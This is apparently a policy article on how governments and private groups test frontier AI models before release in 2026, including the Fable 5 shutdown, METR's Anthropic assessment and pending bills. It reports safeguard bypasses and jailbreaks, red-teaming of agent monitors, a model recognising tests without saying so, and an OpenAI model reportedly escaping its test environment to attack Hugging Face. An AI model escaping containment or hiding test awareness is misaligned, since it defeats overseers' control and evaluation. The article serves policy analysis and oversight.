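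Developers also write the system cards where many readers first see the results. OpenAI's card for Astra summarises UK AISI's main findings among a much larger set of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no UK AISI section because Anthropic declined the institute's test. A reader who relied on these two cards would learn far more about the developers' testing than about the government's.

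### Developers, governments and private evaluators compared

Private evaluators include commercial firms and nonprofits such as METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it acknowledges that they have given it access and free tokens.

| | Developer | Government testers | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Sells the model it tests | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics | Varies; METR is unpaid but needs companies' permission |
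| Access | Everything, including weights and training data | Mostly queries, often with fewer safeguards | From ordinary queries to employee-like access |
| Time | From early training until after release | Often days or weeks | Three days for Apollo Research with Astra; 11 weeks for METR at Anthropic |
| Secret knowledge | Its own trade secrets | Classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers | Company secrets, under confidentiality terms |
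| Comparing rivals | Only with models it can get, usually public ones | Yes, including unreleased models from companies that agree | Yes, with each company's consent |
| Staff and computing | By far the most | Small teams; some computing from developers | Small teams; some computing from developers |
| Freedom to publish | Chooses what to include | UK AISI publishes some results; CAISI's terms are unclear | METR can publish, but companies can redact |

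The column for private evaluators covers very different kinds of work. Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) tested it through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident. This evaluation was no deeper than a typical government test, and in some respects it was shallower.

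Governments can compare companies' models more easily than developers can, since rivals have little reason to show each other their unreleased models. A company that publishes bad news about a competitor also has an obvious conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, doesn't. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks. These services were already public, but CAISI could make the same kind of comparison before release.

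NIST is making such comparisons more systematic. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Developers will find it harder to prepare a model for the test if they can't train on the questions.

The most complete comparisons may never be public. A senior NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not name the companies in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

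### Testing for nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons are the best case for a distinct government role. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a bomb, a tester has to know which details matter, and much of that knowledge is classified. A company could hire physicists but could not give them access to classified information.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

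After a year of this testing, the two sides began to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the main difficulty as one of secrecy on both sides, because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations. They got round it in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
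2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

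All the errors in the test were missed harmful prompts. These made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. With exactly 300, only about 80 would have been harmless, and finding no false alarms in 80 prompts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

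A low false-alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a useful blind test, though Anthropic did not publish how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed.

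The NNSA contributed knowledge that Anthropic's staff could not have produced, and the list of signs let the company use it without learning the secrets behind it. Less is public about the red-teaming itself. Anthropic's account of the classifier gives its accuracy but doesn't describe what a year of attacks on Claude had found, so outsiders can't tell whether the models had been revealing anything dangerous.

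The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, Salem reported that the order could affect the nuclear work (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). A private evaluator could also fall out with a company, but probably not over a military contract.

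### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best case for private evaluators is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI doing the research, which could not be learned by testing a single model before release.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Including the unreleased models makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could make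 that argument, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

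The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Similar internal data from OpenAI or Google would help decide between these explanations, but METR had this kind of access at only one company for the assessment.

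METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

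The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording hid how close Anthropic thought it was. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR and Anthropic mostly agreed about the danger itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

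According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings depended on that material. This is much better than omitting the evidence silently, because readers know the published case is incomplete. But they still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR's own staff did not fully agree.

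While METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic offered it a broader arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced employee-like access for a METR team and named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. A Ukrainian article by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. For the November assessment, it could redact any non-public information. The new terms look better, though much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

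In principle, a government could do this work too. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena the unredacted evidence. METR's advantage was that Anthropic gave it access and allowed it to publish. But Anthropic could have refused, and a company with worse news might.

### Does government testing duplicate the developer's?

Some government testing repeats tests that developers also run. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on its own models, and CAISI and UK AISI used the same benchmark to compare Kimi K3 with American models. Repeating a test is still worthwhile when the first tester has a commercial interest in the score, but it is less likely to reveal a new danger than running a test that someone else designed.

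The best example of such a test is UK AISI's simulation for Astra, which revealed dozens of attacks on outside targets when OpenAI's own test had shown none. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's very large automated search. The joint work in 2025 had already found flaws that the companies then fixed. In these cases, a different approach mattered more than the amount of computing power.

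The outsiders don't have to come from a government, though. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. A well-funded private group could probably have built UK AISI's test for Astra, but it could not have replaced the NNSA.

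Developers have also found things that outside testers could not see, such as cases in which Mythos 5 recognised a test without writing this down. These cases show the value of deeper access, and it would be unfair to blame them on a lack of skill at UK AISI.

Government testers may sometimes miss the same flaws as the developer. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, even though Anthropic had just doubled its safeguards team. CAISI tested both the original and the repaired safeguards, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the first test came before the launch. If it did, CAISI either missed the bypass or considered it too minor to worry about; otherwise, the case isn't evidence about government testing before release.

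The known cases are also a biased sample. Companies often fix a flaw before they describe it, and most government reports to them are private. A dramatic discovery by an outsider is more likely to become public than a week of testing that confirmed what the developer already knew.

A better measure would be the share of the government's findings that the developer had already made. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a developer finds 20 flaws and a government team, working separately, finds ten, five of which the developer already knew about. The developer had apparently found about half of all the flaws, so there are probably about 40. The two teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 15 that attackers could still find.

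If the developer had already known about all ten flaws, the government would have found nothing new, but the complete overlap would still suggest that few flaws remained. That estimate could be too optimistic, because both teams might find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Public accounts of the 2025 joint work don't appear to include the overlap, although the companies could calculate it from their own records without revealing any jailbreaks.

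## Can a government stop a release, and should it be able to?

After a test, the developer decides how to respond to the findings. It can do nothing if it thinks they are minor, or fix the problem, as OpenAI did within one business day when CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions. It can also delay the launch, or limit the model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The most drastic outcome is a government order to withdraw the model.

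The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, and Chinese officials can stop a public chatbot from launching. Britain has no comparable law. The US government first limited the release of a frontier model in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later, it persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

### The Fable 5 shutdown, day by day

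The American and British governments both had a chance to examine Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and company staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release the model on June 9, and that officials did not object.

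CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, later wrote that the government had "cleared" the model. That is probably too strong, since officials had no formal decision to make. But several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for Trump's new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

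On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the bypass on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

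On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Giving access without a licence carried civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

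Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The talks evidently resumed, because Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon over the following days to review the evidence. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards.

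On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, listed the organisations in an annex and extended the permission to their foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

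### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI "czar", claimed the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials said it gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of the more restricted model, according to Fox Business.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, it described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. At the end of June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

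Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the shutdown did almost nothing to hinder attackers, who could have used any of the other models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people ask when defending their own software, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

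CAISI's opinion is also hard to reconcile with the shutdown. Anthropic, the only public source for that opinion, says CAISI considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness, however, and most of the evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic or someone it consulted. Even so, that evidence is much more specific than the administration's talk of a cyber weapon, and it seems more likely to be right.

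### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used the controls only when that failed.

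A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes but no details. The source said the company had never refused to fix anything and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat.

Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and kept Fable 5 online until the letter arrived, so it did decline to withdraw the model voluntarily. But reviewing the report and training the new classifier took roughly two weeks, so when Anthropic was told to fix the bypass or withdraw the model within 90 minutes, its only practical option was to withdraw it.

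Anthropic could instead have suspended Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix or pause access. That may be true, but Anthropic would have had to take the model away from its customers before seeing the evidence against the model.

### Worries about China

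The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about who was using Mythos. A Chinese user could use it to attack American computers, or try to copy its abilities by *distillation*, training another model on its answers.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that supports this explanation. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls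 before Fable 5 came out.

Concern about foreign access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. It would also explain why the government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Once officials had a list of acceptable users, the main problem with that model was solved.

Neither concern seems to have come from a government test. A private company reported the bypass, and the dispute over Mythos was about its customers. The best-known case of a government stopping a frontier model is therefore weak evidence that testing before release gives officials a reason to act. It is stronger evidence that officials may act on other information after testing a model and raising no objection.

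### The legal tool

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which lets it require a licence before an American company sends certain goods or technology abroad. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company, usually in confidence, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs.

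The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

It could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the rule could also apply to businesses that had built the models into their own software. For example, a sales tool that automatically sent an employee's question to Fable 5 might count as giving that employee access.

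It is unclear whether this law covers the use of a chatbot. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, design or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

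The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one.

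The letter's citations were also a poor fit. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to people from every country and did not specify a military-intelligence use.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible. A model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its answers might be too if they contain information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A concern about some answers would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January that would bring remote access under export controls, which suggests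 that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

Herrera and Nolan quote a legal researcher who thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". At least one company sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful. The doubts made little immediate difference to Anthropic, which had to comply that evening or risk penalties, when a court might have taken months to rule.

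### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved companies

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

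OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

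OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But it said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept useful tools from customers and people defending computer systems.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this wording, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

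*Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from the government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

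The two cases are hard to explain by a single standard for safeguards. The government forced Fable 5 offline over a seemingly narrow bypass. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI worked to block each one before launch. The tests did not compare the models directly, but nothing in them suggests that GPT-5.6 had stronger safeguards.

Officials may have cared more about what the models could do. One told Axios in June that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. But GPT-5.6 Sol was at least close to that bar on some tests. OpenAI reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws, while generating about a third as many tokens.

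A simpler explanation is that officials learned from the first case. Asking a company to hold back a model before launch is much less disruptive than taking it away from people who have begun to rely on it.

### Has the voluntary scheme become a licence?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI proved the executive order's voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary approval system. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request to OpenAI showed that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling Anthropic out.

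Conner set out the fullest version of this argument in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and returned to it in October in the legal journal Lawfare. Conner concedes there that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps add up to one because the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, the export controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat to any company that considers refusing a government request.

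A licensing system must at least require companies to get permission before they act and penalize them if they act without it. Executive Order 14409 does neither, and its disclaimer rules out using the section on testing to create a licence. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without violating the order, so the White House official was right about that.

But the disclaimer covers only what that section authorises. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, the letter to Anthropic had imposed a licence requirement under a different law, with penalties. OpenAI had good reason to think it might get a similar letter if it ignored the government's request. An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its defences first. This is hard to reconcile with the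 claim that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description for the most capable American models in June and July 2026, but whether it still fits is less certain. The administration completed its framework in August, and leading developers accepted it, but its text is still secret. Outsiders can't tell whether any companies that have submitted models since then did so because they find the testing useful or because they were afraid to refuse. The clearest evidence that submission is voluntary would be a company that said no to the US government and released a powerful model without consequences.

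The administration also has a serious security argument. A model that can take over a company's network might do a lot of damage in the first weeks after its release, before banks and agencies have used it to find and repair their weaknesses. A 13-day delay would be worthwhile if it prevented even one such attack. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to letting a president do this in secret and without limits.

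The security argument is a good reason for a government to have some power to stop a release, but it doesn't explain why companies can't know the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model at the level of Mythos approved. In that respect, the arrangement was worse for developers than an ordinary licence, where the applicant usually knows the requirements and can challenge a refusal in court.

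Others objected to the harm the intervention itself could do. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, pointed out that all software has flaws that need fixing and asked whether the government could switch off an American model whenever somebody found one. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers, as happened with American satellites and encryption. A customer in Germany who lost Fable 5 overnight might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that the US government can't turn off.

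*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) identifies a more practical problem: the government has no standard process for judging a security concern and no proportionate remedies. Less drastic measures were probably available for Fable 5. Its classifiers already sent suspicious requests to an older model, so Anthropic might have been able to send every request about software vulnerabilities there while it studied Amazon's report. For Mythos 5, officials could have asked Anthropic to cut off any customer they distrusted, as they had apparently done before.

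### Should testing be compulsory?

People who call for "mandatory testing" can mean different things. A law could require developers to let the government test a model but leave the release decision to them. It could also let officials block a model when they find a serious danger. Or it could forbid every release until officials approve it, as supporters of an "FDA for AI" want. Prior approval would make the developer show that a model was safe enough, whereas a blocking power would leave the government to show that it was too dangerous.

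In a statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the action against Fable 5 did not meet these criteria. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay earlier that month. Rozenshtein describes it as allowing the government to block a model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for the rules to apply equally to every frontier developer.

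An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push policymakers to create mandatory evaluations, and that no single lab should make "that decision unilaterally", according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. This is compatible with OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, because a company can accept a compulsory test and still oppose officials choosing its customers. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

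The Just Security article suggests that companies don't want such rules only for the public's benefit. It argues that cooperating with the government lets the leading developers present themselves as trustworthy while keeping competitors out. A compulsory system could make this advantage permanent. OpenAI could send a team of experts to Washington for weeks, but a company with 40 employees would struggle to do the same, and a month without sales would hurt it more.

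This is a good argument against applying one set of rules to everybody. It is weaker against rules that apply only above a high threshold of ability or spending, since small companies rarely train frontier models. Even then, a new competitor would face the full burden just as it was catching up.

Delaying a release harms security as well as business. Defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so each week of delay leaves some of those flaws unrepaired. Giving selected defenders early access reduces this harm, but only for them. A compulsory scheme would also need far more testers than the voluntary one, because CAISI would have to finish every test on time, even when several companies wanted to launch in the same week.

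Another problem with prior approval is that no test can prove a model is safe. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Testers found none in Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within days. If officials approved only models that nobody could jailbreak, they would probably approve none. Anthropic similarly warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly all new releases. Lawmakers would have to decide how much risk to accept and put that into a rule that testers could apply.

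The case for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model after release, as the Fable 5 case showed. Yet the administration's framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose release officials could most easily reverse.

### The bills in Congress

The main proposals in Congress differ most in who would do the testing and what officials could do with the results.

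| Proposal | Main duties for developers | Role for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Submit the most powerful models for testing before release | Energy Department runs the tests |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Publish risk frameworks and hire licensed auditors | CAISI certifies auditors; government testing stays voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Publish risk frameworks and undergo yearly audits | Commerce Department sets minimum standards and licenses assessors |
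| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Keep the ability to slow or shut down powerful systems | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House) | Report safety incidents | Receives the reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Meet a duty of care | Can block unsafe models |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to compulsory government testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would apply to developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power. The Energy Department is a sensible choice for nuclear risks because it already has the classified knowledge those tests need, but it would have to build or borrow much of the hacking expertise now at CAISI and the NSA.

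The Great American AI Act is a draft by House members of both parties. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would establish CAISI in law. A commerce secretary can presumably now reorganise or close CAISI without asking Congress. The draft would also place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

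In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan turned one part of that draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

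The FRONTIER Act would require a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The framework would have to explain how the company uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also undergo a deeper assessment by a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them.

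These thresholds would protect small competitors, but they could also exempt a dangerous model that costs relatively little to build. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

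In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's main defence was that other AI models could find the same flaws. That would not be enough by itself under the bill's definition, which excludes information the public can already get in a similar form only if the source is something other than an AI model of this kind. Anthropic could still argue that a few minor vulnerabilities were very unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. With a written standard like this, the two sides would at least have been arguing about something they could both try to estimate.

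Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that Homeland Security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would give the government a clearer legal basis than export controls for acting in an emergency like the one it saw in Fable 5. It could also cover a model that a company was still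 testing, which a rule about releases would miss.

By September, senators were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws would be a large concession for states such as California and New York, which already have their own rules.

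The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that a consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

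## What are the risks of giving governments early access?

Even a voluntary test gives more people access to an unreleased model, and sometimes to a list of its weaknesses. These people work for governments that also spy on other countries and compete with their allies.

### Leaks and theft

The most damaging thing a tester could lose is a model's weights, but government testers of closed models seem to get them rarely, if ever. A thief is more likely to get a login to a version with reduced safeguards, which the developer can revoke, or a report describing an unfixed jailbreak. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports in 2025, and each could have helped an attacker until OpenAI fixed the problem.

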